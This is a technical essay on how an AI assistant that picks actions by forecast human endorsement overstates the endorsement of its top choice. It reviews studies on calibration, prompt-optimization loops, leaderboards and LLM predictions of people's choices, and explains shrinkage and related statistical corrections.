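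*Calibrating Predictions to Decisions* (Zhao, Kim and colleagues, 2021) introduced decision calibration for predictors that give probabilities to someone who must choose an action. A predictor is decision calibrated if the average loss that the decision maker calculates from its forecasts equals the average loss they then suffer. For endorsement, the loss is the share of people who don't approve, so decision calibration means an average shortfall of zero. *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues, 2025) calls this guarantee "no surprises". It calls a second guarantee "no regrets", meaning that no other way of using the forecasts would have led to a lower average loss. When the forecast is a single probability, as in that paper, perfect calibration provides both.

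Zhao and colleagues tested their method on a network that identifies seven kinds of skin lesion with about 90 percent accuracy. In one example, a hospital uses the network's probabilities to decide whether to treat a patient. The hospital's actual loss was generally much greater than the loss calculated from those probabilities. The method groups cases by the decision that the forecasts lead to, measures the average error in each group, and adjusts the forecasts by that amount. It repeats this for the groupings with the largest errors. Afterwards, the calculated and actual losses almost matched.

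*High-Dimensional Prediction for Sequential Decision Making* (Noarov, Ramalingam and colleagues, 2023) later applied the condition to the forecasts for every option. Suppose the assistant has the same ten options for handling every overdue bill. For each option, the forecasts for all ten must be right on average over the rounds in which that option ranked first. This requires 100 averages to be right, ten for each option that could rank first.

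The condition rules out some kinds of regret as well as the average shortfall. Suppose that, over the rounds in which the assistant chose to pay and send a notice, its forecasts averaged 70 percent for that option and 64 percent for waiting for approval. If both averages are right, waiting in all those rounds would have lowered endorsement by 6 percentage points. The same reasoning applies to every pair of options, so the assistant could not have gained by replacing one option with another every time it chose the first. The possible gain from such a replacement is called *swap regret*.

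Kiyani, Hassani and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts*, point out that a rule based on the full list of forecasts might still do better than taking the top-ranked option. They also prove that, for someone who knows only that the forecasts satisfy this condition, no other rule based on the forecasts guarantees a higher average endorsement.

The predictor in the shared-level example fails this test. If the ten wordings appear in random order, each ranks first equally often, and its forecast in those rounds is 5.9 points too high on average. The forecasts for the other nine are about 0.7 points too low. These errors cancel out, so averaging over all ten wordings hides them.

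Decision calibration concerns averages, so it allows large errors that cancel. If the top forecast is 80 percent in half the rounds and 60 percent in the other half, and actual endorsement is always 70 percent, the average shortfall is zero even though the predictor is not calibrated at the top. Errors can also cancel between types of request. Gopalan and Hu (2025), in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, give the example of a medical predictor that is calibrated for the general population but not for patients with a particular history. A stricter condition, *multicalibration*, requires calibration within each of many specified groups. An operator could likewise check calibration separately for requests about money and requests about health.

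Decision calibration also doesn't guarantee that the forecasts for unchosen options are right. The full condition used by Noarov and colleagues makes them right on average over each set of rounds, but any one of them may be wrong. Their method also requires the outcome for every option after each round. An operator who has outcomes only for chosen options can check only the forecasts for those options, so the others are unconstrained. In the rounds where the assistant paid and sent a notice, its forecast of 70 percent endorsement could be exactly right, but the option of waiting for approval, which it forecast at 64 percent, could have received 76 percent. The average shortfall would be zero, but the assistant would lose 6 points of endorsement every time it made that choice.

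## How large the gap is in measured systems

Measuring the shortfall requires the true value of the top-ranked option. When the options are AI models or instructions for them, researchers can estimate that value by testing the winner on items that weren't used to choose it. In such tests, winners' original scores have proved too high by a tenth of a point to more than 20 points. The evidence on forecasts of human judgment is less direct, and some of it suggests that the top-ranked option could beat its forecast.

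### Models that rewrite their own instructions

In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) let Qwen language models rewrite their own instructions for three tasks: sorting questions into 50 types (TREC), sorting bank customers' messages into 77 types (Banking77), and solving school math problems (GSM8K).

1. The model starts with a one-sentence instruction, such as "Classify the question."
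2. It reads four of its own mistakes and writes four new versions of the instruction.
3. A program scores the current instruction and the new versions on the same set of test items.
4. The best new version replaces the current instruction if it scores higher.
5. The loop repeats for about 20 rounds, always with the same test items.

Hu and Tang also tested the instructions on 600 held-out items that the loop never used for selection. In their main study, which they planned in writing before the first run, they ran each of four combinations of model and task eight times. With 16 selection items, the final score exceeded held-out accuracy by 13 to 20 points. With 256 selection items, the gap was 1 to 5 points. On Banking77, the loops with 16 items raised their own scores by 12.5 points while held-out accuracy stayed about the same.

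Using more selection items always made the reported score more accurate, but it didn't always lead to a better instruction. On TREC, going from 16 items to 256 raised the smaller model's real gain from 13.7 to 24.2 points and the larger model's from 14.0 to 20.4. On GSM8K, it made no detectable difference to the real gain, because hardly any rewrite helped much.

Two published tools for improving prompts, GEPA and MIPROv2, also overestimated their gains. With 16 validation items, GEPA's own scores implied a gain of 38.8 points on TREC, but the real gain was 19.2. On GSM8K, the scores implied a gain of 6.2 points for a program that was 0.9 points worse than the original.

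### Where the noise model fit and where it missed

Hu and Tang's noise model gives the formula already stated for the expected shortfall, with an expected maximum of 1.03 for four options. The model also allows for an error common to all four rewrites. They share this error because the program compares each of them with the same current instruction.

The first check of the model split the 600 items into two parts. One part, of 8 to 256 items, was used to pick the best rewrite in each round, and the rest were used to measure how much of its lead over the average rewrite was real. With 16 items used for picking, the real share of the lead ranged from 1 to 51 percent across nine settings. The model predicted this share with an average error of 3 percentage points when it used the actual distribution of the rewrites' effects, and 6 points when it assumed a normal distribution. Assuming a normal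 distribution overestimated the real share where a few rewrites were disastrous. The same could happen with endorsement, because one option that nearly everyone rejects widens the spread of the forecasts without making the differences among the best options more reliable.

The second check used the loops themselves. The table shows how far, in points, the measured gain of an accepted rewrite exceeded its real gain.

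| Selection items | First round, measured | First round, model | Later replacements, measured | Later replacements, model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 9.1 | 9.0 | 5.2 | 9.7 |
| 64 | 3.2 | 3.8 | 1.9 | 3.7 |
| 256 | 0.1 | 1.3 | 0.5 | 1.1 |

The first-round predictions are close to the measurements only on average. With 16 items, the prediction for the smaller model was 5.9 points on TREC, compared with a measured 1.9, and 7.0 on Banking77, compared with a measured 12.9. Each of these figures comes from only four to six rewrites.

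When a rewrite replaced an instruction that the loop itself had selected, the model's prediction was about twice the measured figure. A likely reason is that the current instruction was selected partly by luck on the same items, so a new one had to beat an inflated score. Hu and Tang call this *lock-in* and say their results are consistent with it but don't prove it.

The first round is the closest comparison for a system that chooses by forecast endorsement, because each request brings new options. The figures of 13 to 20 points include luck that built up over many rounds. They would be more relevant if the system kept revising its top-ranked option and judged each revision with the same predictor.

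The errors in these loops also have a different source, the small number of test items, so adding items reduces them. The variances that Hu and Tang report imply that the error in a measured gain has a standard deviation of roughly 4 to 11 points with 16 items and 1 to 3 points with 256. A predictor of endorsement also makes errors because it lacks knowledge about the people concerned, and asking it the same question 256 times would average out only the random variation in its answers.

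Hu and Tang corrected much of the overstatement, but the corrections didn't help the loops choose better instructions. Shrinking each winner's lead by an amount estimated from the loop's own item-by-item results cut the average overstatement from 5.0 points to within 0.6 points of zero. Scoring the first and latest instructions on 64 fresh items removed the average bias in the reported gain, although single estimates were still off by about 6 points. Stricter rules for accepting a rewrite did not produce better final instructions than keeping whichever version scored higher.

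### Leaderboards and tuned prompts

A leaderboard ranks AI models by their average score on a fixed set of tasks, so the leader's score usually includes some luck. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimated the size of this effect for 14 benchmarks. They repeatedly drew a smaller random sample of the tasks, ranked the models again, and recorded how far the winner's score on the sample exceeded its score on the full set. They scaled the average excess to the full number of tasks.

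The leading scores were an estimated 0.09 to 3.86 points too high, with the smallest error on a benchmark with 988 tasks and the largest on one with 50. On SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 programming tasks, two of the 173 entries tied for the lead at 79.2 percent, and their score was an estimated 0.9 points too high. Seven of the 13 increases in the benchmark's top score during 2025 were smaller than that. To check the correction, Xu and colleagues picked leaders on half the tasks and tested them on the other half. The leaders' scores were off by an average of 2.4 points before the correction and 0.7 after it.

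The overstatement was smaller than 173 entries might suggest because most of them were too far behind to win by luck. Only 13 had ranges of plausible ranks that overlapped at the top. A long list of candidate behaviors would likewise cause little overstatement if only a few had a realistic chance of ranking first.

In *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, Yang Xu, Jiefu Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when developers tune a prompt and then report the best version's score. They used eleven open-weight models, two tuning methods, and math and law questions from the exam benchmark MMLU-Pro. The best version's score exceeded their reference value by an average of 1.0 to 3.1 points, depending on subject and method.

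Much of that gap probably reflects real differences in quality between the prompts rather than selection error. The reference value is the expected score of a rule that picks a shortlisted prompt at random, favoring better ones. At the setting used, a prompt that scores 10 points higher is only about 11 percent more likely to be picked, so the reference is close to the shortlist's plain average, which the best prompt should beat even without luck.

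Yang Xu and colleagues also picked the winner on one part of the questions and tested it on the rest. The resulting scores were 0.7 to 0.9 points below the winner's score on the full set. This difference is a better estimate of the selection error, and if anything slightly too high, because a winner picked on fewer questions tends to be a little worse.

Both studies are about sampling error in test scores. They show that some overstatement remains even with careful measurement, but they can't show how large the errors are in a language model's forecasts about people.

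### How well language models predict people's choices

Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, had about 2,900 Americans and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 choose between pairs of life stories. The stories differed in income, length of life, work, family and many other details. The model made its choices before the human results were public, so it could not have learned those results in training.

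The model's choice predicted a person's choice better than another person's choice did, with a correlation of 0.33 compared with 0.22. When the model reasoned before answering, the correlation was 0.36. Abdel Haq and colleagues estimate that the model identified the majority's true preference in 86 percent of pairs when it answered immediately and 92 percent when it reasoned first.

A model can correctly predict which option most people prefer without correctly predicting how many prefer it. When the model answered the same question twice without reasoning, it gave the same answer about 92 percent of the time, while people split 71 to 29 on average. An operator who asked the model a question 100 times and counted its answers as votes would therefore often forecast nearly unanimous support for the winning option, when actual support would be far lower.

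The study also estimated the income value that people and the model placed on each of 28 basic stories. Predicting the model's valuations from people's gave a slope of 1.00 for immediate answers and 1.28 for reasoned ones, neither significantly different from 1. The slope test needs the reverse prediction, of people's valuations from the model's. Dividing the published squared correlations by the published slopes gives reverse slopes of about 0.84 for immediate answers and 0.45 for reasoned ones. These figures are rough, with only 28 stories, but they suggest that the differences between the model's valuations were, if anything, too large, which would produce a shortfall.

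The participants said which life they would want for themselves and spent a median of 2.2 minutes on each choice. Endorsing an AI's behavior after a day of discussion is a different kind of judgment, so the model's accuracy may not carry over to it.

*Digital twins* are language models that imitate particular people. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025, *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*) built them from people's answers to more than 500 questions, then compared the twins with the people on 164 outcomes in 19 new studies. The correlation between a person's answer and their twin's averaged only 0.20. This low correlation matters less for endorsement, because the forecast is about the group rather than which of its members approve.

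The errors in the group averages matter more. The twins' average answer differed from the people's by 0.35 standard deviations. On a yes-or-no question with 60 percent approval, an error of that size would be about 17 percentage points, nearly three times the standard deviation assumed for the overdue bill. The comparison is loose because many outcomes were ratings and the study compared answers to different questions, not options for one request.

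Some errors may be in the same direction for every option. The twins were more accepting of hiring by algorithm than the people they imitated, and they found targeted advertising less intrusive. A predictor with a similar bias could overestimate endorsement for everything an AI assistant might do. This would add to the shortfall without changing the ranking.

Peng and colleagues also found that the twins' answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. That variation is between people answering the same question, so the result doesn't mean that forecasts for different options would be too close together.

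### Headline tests in which every outcome is known

Between 2013 and 2015, the website Upworthy tested tens of thousands of headlines by showing different visitors different headlines for the same article. The public archive of these experiments records how often people clicked on each version, including the losing versions that a record of only the chosen headlines would omit. However, the archive measures clicks rather than endorsement.

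Jung and An (2026), in *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior*, tested whether language models could tell which of two headlines got more clicks. On 2,892 pairs, Qwen3-8B was right 53.7 percent of the time when asked which headline it would click, hardly better than chance. Claude Opus 5.5, a much stronger model, got 72.1 percent. After training on click records from earlier experiments, Qwen3-8B reached 82.7 to 87.4 percent, depending on the training method.

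These pairs were easier than most because Jung and An had picked headlines with clearly different click rates. When the best trained model ranked all the headlines in an experiment (about four on average), its first choice was the most-clicked one 47 percent of the time.

The benefit of training also depended on the behavior. Training clearly helped in predicting likes on short videos, but on news clicks, a prompted model that knew the reader's history did about as well as the trained one. Neither was far above chance at predicting how long people would watch a video. Good results on headlines are therefore weak evidence about endorsement. As Jung and An point out, people may click on a headline even though they dislike clickbait.

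### The 39 percent finding

Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing*, used the same archive to test whether a language model predicts the size of an effect correctly. They took 417 experiments in which one headline was a question and the other was not, and had gpt-4o-mini forecast each headline's click rate. Questions lowered the actual click rate by an average of 0.116 percentage points. The model's forecasts, averaged over ten answers per headline, were only 0.045 points lower for questions, or 39 percent of the actual effect. Given the standard errors, the true share could be anywhere from about 13 to 65 percent.

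Persson and colleagues then corrected the forecasts by using other experiments to learn how forecasts related to actual clicks. Their two most flexible methods brought the estimate to 62 and 68 percent of the human effect. They regard the gap as closed because the remaining difference is within sampling error, but the estimates are still about a third too low.

Jung and An found a similar error in newer models. Opus 5.5 underestimated the disadvantage of question headlines by more than half, and the untrained Qwen model favored them.

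If a predictor understates all differences between options, the top-ranked option can do better than forecast, depending on the noise. Suppose the predictor in the overdue-bill example reproduces only 39 percent of each option's true distance from the mean of 60 percent, then adds an independent error. With ten options, the slope formula gives these results.

| Standard deviation of the added error | Average top forecast | Average actual endorsement | Shortfall in points |
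|---|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 66.7% | 68.9% | −2.2 |
| 6 points | 70.4% | 65.7% | 4.7 |

The two effects cancel when the added error has a standard deviation of about 3.9 points. The headline result doesn't show whether a predictor's added error is above or below that level. It is an average over 417 experiments, which largely averages out the errors on individual headlines that cause the optimizer's curse. It also covers only one feature, and a model can underestimate the effect of question marks but still overestimate the differences between headlines for other reasons.

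By contrast, the life-preferences study suggests that forecast differences are too large, and Peng and colleagues cite earlier research in which language models overestimated the effects of experiments. An operator therefore shouldn't use the 39 percent figure as a reason to widen the differences between forecasts or to expect results better than forecast.

A researcher could use the Upworthy archive to measure the gap for clicks. For each experiment, they would forecast every headline's click rate, pick the headline with the highest forecast, and subtract its actual click rate from that forecast.

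### A dataset that would measure the shortfall

None of these studies measured how far endorsement after a stated process of reflection falls short of its forecast. Researchers could build a dataset for this in four steps.

1. Researchers write 100 requests with ten options each, and record a forecast for every option before anyone judges it.
2. They draw a random panel for each request from the stated group and take it through the stated process of reflection.
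3. Every panel member judges all ten options for the request, in random order.
4. The researchers compare the forecast for each top-ranked option with the share of the panel that approved of it.

In the overdue-bill example, the shortfall has a standard deviation of about 5 points across requests. With 100 requests and exact measurement, the average shortfall would have a standard error of 0.5 points. Sampling error from panels of 50 people would raise the standard error to about 0.9 points, still small enough to detect an average shortfall of 5.5 points.

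This would take 5,000 people if each considered one request, or 1,000 if each considered five. Stanford's forum on AI agents had 503 participants. Using the same people for several requests would make the average less precise, because a panel that happened to like AI assistants would affect the results for all of its requests.

Researchers could estimate the slope from the same data, because the panel judges every option. They could also drop options at random to measure how the shortfall grows as the number of options rises from two to ten. To measure regret, they should use one half of the panel to identify the best option and the other half to measure how many people endorse it, because the option with the highest measured endorsement may have ranked first by luck in who was on the panel.

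## Correcting forecasts before choosing

An operator can correct the forecasts before the system ranks the options, using a small set of cases in which a panel judged every option. The usual correction is *shrinkage*, which moves each forecast toward the average for similar options, with noisier forecasts moving further. Shrinkage usually lowers the forecast endorsement for the top-ranked option, and it sometimes changes which option ranks first.

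### Shrinkage step by step

*The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* quotes Smith and Winkler's remedy for the curse, which is to combine the estimates with prior knowledge about the true values before ranking the options. The steps for forecasts of endorsement are as follows.

1. Choose a *comparison class*, a set of options similar to the ones that the system will rank. For the overdue bill, it could be all the ways in which an assistant might handle a payment.
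2. Run a pilot. The predictor forecasts every option for a sample of requests from the class, and panels judge all of them, including options that the system would never choose.
3. Estimate the spread of true endorsement. The average measured endorsement gives the mean, *μ*. The variance of measured endorsement, minus the variance that comes from sampling the panel, gives *τ*².
4. Estimate the spread of forecast error. If forecasts in the pilot are too high on average, subtract the excess from every forecast. The variance of forecast minus endorsement, again without the panel's sampling variance, gives *σ*².
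5. Correct each forecast *f*:

corrected forecast = *μ* + *τ*²/(*τ*² + *σ*²) × (*f* − *μ*).

6. Rank the corrected forecasts and carry out the highest.

In the overdue-bill example, panels of 50 people would add a sampling variance of about 47. The operator would measure a variance of about 111 for endorsement and 83 for the forecast differences. Subtracting 47 from each gives 64 and 36, so

corrected forecast = 60 + 0.64 × (raw forecast − 60).

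An operator who forgot the subtraction would use a factor of 0.57 and shrink too far.

If all the forecasts are equally noisy, the operator can find the correction factor more simply by fitting a line that predicts endorsement from forecast across the pilot and using its slope. This also works for a predictor that understates differences. For example, if forecasts reproduce only 39 percent of the true differences and have an added error of 3 points, the slope is 1.33, so the correction moves the forecasts further apart.

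A pilot with ten requests, ten options per request and a new panel of 50 people for each request needs 500 participants. The slope would have a standard error of about 0.08, so the operator's estimate could easily be anywhere from 0.48 to 0.80. Across that range, the corrected value of a 75 percent forecast would be between 67 and 72 percent.

*SAGE* (2026) works through the same steps for a mental-health chatbot called Ash. In each of eight rounds, the developers gave different users different versions of the chatbot's instructions. They kept the version with the largest gain in the share of users who returned the next day, provided it passed safety checks. One round had no winner, and the winning gains from the other seven, compounded, implied an improvement of 29.4 percent. The developers then fitted a prior to all 19 versions they had tried. True gains had an estimated mean of 1.0 percent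 and a standard deviation of 1.9, while the average standard error of a measured gain was 3.1. After shrinkage, the estimated total improvement was 13.2 percent.

### When shrinkage changes the choice

With equal, independent noise, shrinkage leaves the order of the forecasts unchanged, so the system chooses the same behavior. But if the top forecast is 75 percent, the operator now promises just under 70, and that matters when the operator compares the figure with something outside the list. For example, if the assistant must ask a person whenever forecast endorsement is below 70 percent, it can act without asking under the raw forecast but has to ask under the corrected one.

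The order can change when some forecasts are noisier than others, a case Smith and Winkler also considered. Suppose the predictor's training data contain few verdicts on assistants that dispute a bill and many on assistants that show the payment and wait. The predictor forecasts 78 percent for disputing, with an error standard deviation of 10 points, and 74 percent for waiting, with a standard deviation of 3 points.

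- Disputing: 60 + 64/(64 + 100) × 18 = 67.0 percent.
- Waiting: 60 + 64/(64 + 9) × 14 = 72.3 percent.

After the correction, waiting ranks first. A system that used the raw forecasts would choose disputing instead. In cases like this, that choice would lose about 5 points of endorsement on average, although it would turn out better than waiting in about 22 percent of them.

A reader of *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* gave a similar example in the comments. Ten boxes contain gold coins, and each has a label estimating how many. One box is labeled 50, with almost no error. The other nine labels have large errors, and the highest is 60, but each of those nine boxes contains 45 coins. A chooser could tell from the labels that the box labeled 60 was a worse choice than the box labeled 50. The nine noisy labels have a variance of about 72, and random error alone would produce about 67,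 so hardly any of the spread could come from real differences between the boxes. Shrinking the label of 60 toward the average of the nine gives about 49, just below the reliable 50.

Choosing well is harder if the operator can't tell which forecasts are noisy. Suppose the error has a standard deviation of 3 points for half of all forecasts and 20 points for the other half. An option forecast at 75 percent then has an expected endorsement of 66.6 percent, but one forecast at 85 percent has an expected endorsement of only 64.6 percent, because a forecast that high almost always comes from the noisy half. A comment on the forum post *The Optimizer's Curse and Wrong-Way Reductions* cites work by Denrell and Liu on this effect, in which extreme performance is a sign of unreliability. The pilot should therefore be large enough to estimate the error separately for different kinds of option.

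### Errors that the options share

If the predictor misjudges how people feel about a request, part of its error is the same for all ten options. Hu and Tang derive a correction for this case. It treats the average forecast for the request separately from each option's distance from that average:

corrected forecast = *μ* + *b* × (average forecast − *μ*) + *w* × (*f* − average forecast).

Let *σ*ᵢ² be the variance of the error specific to each option, *σ*ₛ² the variance of the shared error, and *n* the number of options. If the options' true endorsements are independent, then

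*w* = *τ*²/(*τ*² + *σ*ᵢ²) and *b* = *τ*²/(*τ*² + *σ*ᵢ² + *nσ*ₛ²).

Suppose half of the error variance of 36 is shared. Then *w* is 0.78 and *b* is 0.24. In the typical list, which averages 60 percent, the top forecast of 75 becomes 71.7, compared with 69.6 if the errors were independent. The shared error cannot have caused the top forecast's lead over the other options, so that lead deserves more trust than it would if the errors were independent. The list's average deserves less trust, so if all ten forecasts were 10 points higher, the corrected top forecast would rise by only 2.4 points.

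The operator can estimate both factors from the pilot without knowing the separate variances. The slope test already described gives *w*. The operator estimates *b* by fitting a line that predicts each request's average endorsement from its average forecast. These two slopes also give the right correction when the options share part of their true endorsement. But each request supplies only one point for estimating *b*, so a pilot with ten requests gives a poor estimate however many options it includes.

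Forecasts alone cannot reveal an error that affects every request. Hu and Tang shrank the gains reported by their self-improvement loops, but errors of −8.5 to +5.8 points remained within particular combinations of model and task because all the candidates shared those errors.

Trusted judgments of a few options can expose such errors. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) recommends running this check on language models that compare texts, separately for each model and task. Among the 15 models tested, cheap ones strongly favored longer answers, but the most advanced ones did not. An operator who switches to a new predictor therefore needs to repeat the check.

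### Why repeated answers understate the error

Asking the language model for the same forecast many times can't replace the panel for estimating the error, because the spread of its answers measures only the random part. Suppose the total error has a standard deviation of 6 points, and repeated answers to one question have a standard deviation of 3. Random error then accounts for 9 of the total variance of 36, and the other 27 comes from error that is the same in every answer to a given question.

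Averaging 100 answers removes nearly all of the random error, but the remaining error has a standard deviation of 5.2 points. The standard error of the average is only 0.3 points. An operator who used the standard error for *σ* would apply almost no shrinkage, and with ten options the top forecast would still be 4.4 points too high on average.

*How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?* (Huang, Wu and Wang, 2025) describes the same problem in surveys of simulated people. In its example, the true share is 40 percent, but the model's simulated respondents average 60 percent. The confidence interval is too wide to be useful with six or fewer simulated answers, and so narrow that it excludes the true share with 18 or more.

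Their solution uses similar questions that real people have already answered. They compute intervals from different numbers of simulated answers and check how often the intervals contain the human result. They then use the largest number for which the intervals rarely miss it. For yes-or-no questions, this number also indicates how many real respondents would provide as much information as the model. As with shrinkage, the estimate of the model's error comes from human answers.

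### Other ways to correct the top forecast

The operator can use one predictor to choose the option and a second to produce the forecast it reports. If their errors are independent, the second predictor's forecasts for the chosen options are right on average. In practice, separate models often share errors. If the errors have the same size and a correlation of 0.5, half of the 5.5-point shortfall remains. Using the second predictor only for reporting also gives up a possible gain, because averaging the two predictors before choosing would raise actual endorsement from 69.8 to 70.9 percent if their errors are independent.

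An operator could use cross-fitting, training one predictor on half of the judged cases and another on the rest. Each predictor picks an option, the other predictor forecasts that option's endorsement, and the operator averages the two forecasts. The average estimates endorsement for options picked using half of the cases, which tend to be slightly worse than an option picked using all of them.

**Bootstrap correction** simulates the choice many times and measures the average overstatement. The version used for the Ash chatbot drew true gains from the fitted prior, added noise, picked the highest result and recorded how much its measured gain exceeded its true gain. Subtracting each round's average excess gave a total improvement of 11.1 percent, close to the 13.2 percent from shrinkage. For the overdue bill, this method would subtract 5.5 points from every top forecast, whereas shrinkage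 would subtract 5.4 points from a forecast of 75 percent and 9 from one of 85. Other versions resample the original data and need no prior, but Berman and colleagues point out that the standard resampling version is unreliable when options are nearly tied.

**Conditional inference on winners**, developed by Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey, also needs no prior. It accounts for the fact that the winning forecast must have been higher than the runner-up. The corrected value is the true endorsement at which the observed forecast would be the median of all winning forecasts. With an error standard deviation of 6 points and a winning forecast of 75 percent, the corrected value is about 72 percent if the runner-up is at 70, but about 51 percent if the runner-up is at 74. This makes the method far too sensitive to the runner-up's forecast for practical use. A hybrid version prevents such extreme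 results by limiting the range of values it considers.

Berman and colleagues compared these statistical corrections in simulations and found that none was best for every aim. One simulation imitated experiments on Optimizely, a platform for testing versions of web pages, with two to ten versions per experiment. The table shows which method they recommend for that setting.

| Aim | Recommended method |
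|---|---|
| An estimate for the chosen version that is right on average | Cross-fitting |
| A small squared error in that estimate | Shrinkage |
| A 95 percent interval that contains the true value 95 percent of the time | Empirical likelihood, which finds the values that are compatible with the data |
| Low regret | Choosing the highest uncorrected result |

The ranking also changed as the number of versions grew, with bootstrap corrections overtaking shrinkage on squared error. Shrinkage was at a disadvantage in these simulations because its prior came only from the versions in the same experiment, and a handful of versions gives a poor estimate of the true spread. A pilot with hundreds of judged options would give a better one. The regret result applies to the usual case, where all estimates have similar noise, so it doesn't contradict choosing to wait rather than dispute.

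### Hybrid shrinkage

Ordinary shrinkage can overcorrect the forecast for an option that really is exceptional. In *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues (2025) present a method developed at Meta that shrinks extreme results less. It replaces the prior variance *τ*² with (*d*² + *τ*²)/4, where *d* is the distance between the raw estimate and the prior mean. The table shows the results of both methods for the overdue-bill example.

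| Raw forecast | Ordinary shrinkage | Hybrid shrinkage |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | 63.2% | 61.9% |
| 75% | 69.6% | 70.0% |
| 90% | 79.2% | 86.1% |

Mudd and colleagues tested the method on 167 experiments that Meta had repeated with new participants. Ordinary shrinkage predicted the repeat results with 12 percent less average error than the uncorrected estimates, and hybrid shrinkage with 21 percent less.

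In a longer version of the paper, Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues (2026) compare the methods in simulations. Ordinary shrinkage was best when its prior was correct, but hybrid shrinkage was better when the prior mean was far off or a few true effects were very large. With enough very large effects, ordinary shrinkage was worse than no correction. They also simulated selection on a second measure that the analysis ignored, as when an assistant considers only options that pass a separate safety check. In those simulations, hybrid shrinkage had less bias but a larger squared error.

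Hybrid shrinkage is a risky default for forecasts of endorsement. In Meta's experiments, the number of participants determines the size of the random error, so an extreme result is likely to be partly real. The size of a language model's errors is less well known, and an extreme forecast may reflect an unusually large error. In the example with two levels of noise, a forecast of 85 percent needed more shrinkage than one of 75 percent. The operator should use the hybrid method only if high forecasts in the pilot were mostly right.

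### When the pilot misleads

Shrinkage gives the wrong correction if the comparison class is wrong. Suppose an operator applies the payment correction to health requests, for which average endorsement is 45 percent and the spreads are the same. A forecast of 75 percent should become 64.2, but the operator gets 69.6. The wrong average can also change which option is chosen. If options like disputing and waiting averaged more than about 71 percent endorsement, disputing would have the higher corrected forecast, because shrinkage would lower its forecast less or even raise it. A narrower class makes the average more relevant but leaves fewer cases to estimate it from.

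Another mistake is to base the prior only on past winners, which is easy to do when the record includes only chosen options. Past winners in the overdue-bill example average 69.8 percent endorsement. Shrinking toward that figure instead of 60 percent turns a forecast of 75 percent into 73.1, when the right value is 69.6. In the published results for the Ash chatbot, applying the same method to the seven winning versions alone gives a prior mean of 3.6 percent and a total improvement of about 28 percent, almost the same as the uncorrected 29.4.

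A pilot also provides little guidance about options that are unlike any it contained. It may not include an assistant that negotiates a discount with the biller, and the predictor's error for that option could be much larger than usual. Very high forecasts cause a similar problem. In a pilot of 1,000 options, only about six would have raw forecasts above 85 percent, but with 100 options per request, the top forecast averages 85 percent. The operator would be relying on the normal model where there are hardly any data to check it. Adding top-ranked options from long lists to the pilot would help, as long as the operator analyzes them separately.

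Small pilots can make decisions worse. Hu and Tang used a small pilot to set a rule for accepting rewritten instructions in loops with 16 test items. The final instructions were on average 2.1 points less accurate than those from loops that kept whichever instructions scored higher, though this difference could be due to chance. On math problems, where the pilot was a single run, they were 5.7 points less accurate.

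### The objection that the prior is a guess

Some readers of *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* were not convinced by the Bayesian solution. One wrote that it wasn't obvious which prior to use. Another objected that adjusting the estimates only produces new estimates, which could have the same problem. They have a point, because a corrected forecast still needs adjusting for selection unless the prior is right, and no one can be sure that it is.

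But an operator who uses raw forecasts also makes an assumption, which is that the correct factor is 1. That holds only if the forecasts have no error or true endorsement varies without limit. Neither is plausible when endorsement is a share of people between 0 and 100 percent.

A rough prior is usually better than none. In the overdue-bill example, the true standard deviation of endorsement is 8 points. If the prior's mean and the error size are right, any guess at that standard deviation above about 3.7 points makes the average top forecast more accurate than the raw one. If the standard deviation and error size are right, the correction still helps when the mean is wrong by up to 15 points in either direction. These limits apply to the accuracy of the top option's forecast endorsement. When some forecasts are noisier than others, a bad prior can also lead to a worse choice, so the operator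 should repeat the ranking with several plausible priors. For example, waiting ranks above disputing for any class average below about 71 percent. If the operator can't rule out a higher average, a panel should judge more options of both kinds before the assistant acts on either forecast.

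## Scoring a predictor when only the chosen behavior is judged

A pilot in which panels judge every option is expensive, so most of an operator's evidence will come from ordinary use, where the panel judges only what the assistant did. With that evidence, the operator can measure how far the panel's endorsement falls short of the top forecast, but not whether the panel would have endorsed another option more.

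### What the outcomes can establish

The operator can calculate the average shortfall from the log, but that average no longer applies if the procedure changes, for example if the operator doubles the number of options or changes the predictor.

The operator can also check calibration at the top by fitting a line that predicts the chosen option's endorsement from its forecast. A predictor calibrated at the top gives a slope of 1 and no average shortfall. The raw forecasts in the overdue-bill example give a slope of 0.64. To distinguish 0.64 from 1 by two standard errors, the operator needs about 40 rounds with panels of 100 people, or about 1,900 rounds with one verdict each.

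Both checks make the predictor look overconfident, even though its errors average zero across all ten options. In the log, forecasts average 75.4 percent and outcomes average 69.8 percent. The typical (root-mean-square) error is 7.6 points for the chosen options and 6 points for all options. An auditor who thought the predictor was too optimistic might subtract 5.5 points from every forecast. That would make the top forecasts right on average but leave forecasts for the other nine options about 6 points too low on average.

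### Two predictors with the same record

Suppose two companies offer the same assistant in different countries, each with its own predictor. In every round, both predictors give the forecasts in this table, and both assistants show the payment and wait.

| Option | Forecast in both logs | Outcome in both logs | True endorsement, country A | True endorsement, country B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Show the payment and wait | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% |
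| Pay and send a notice | 64% | None | 64% | 64% |
| Ask whether the user disputes the bill | 58% | None | 58% | 85% |
| Pay at once | 45% | None | 45% | 45% |

The predictor in country A is right about everything, while the one in country B misses an option that is 15 points better in every round. The two logs are identical, so any score calculated from them is also identical. The average shortfall is zero in both, and a thousand more rounds would only add matching entries.

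Without further assumptions, the operator can only put limits on what the log leaves out, an approach that *DOLCE* (2025) traces to work by Manski in 1990. The chosen option got 70 percent and no option can get more than 100, so regret is between 0 and 30 points. If the operator assumes that no forecast is off by more than 10 points, then no unchosen option could exceed 74 percent, and regret would be at most 4 points. That assumption is true in country A but not in country B, and the operator could not tell from either log which country they were in.

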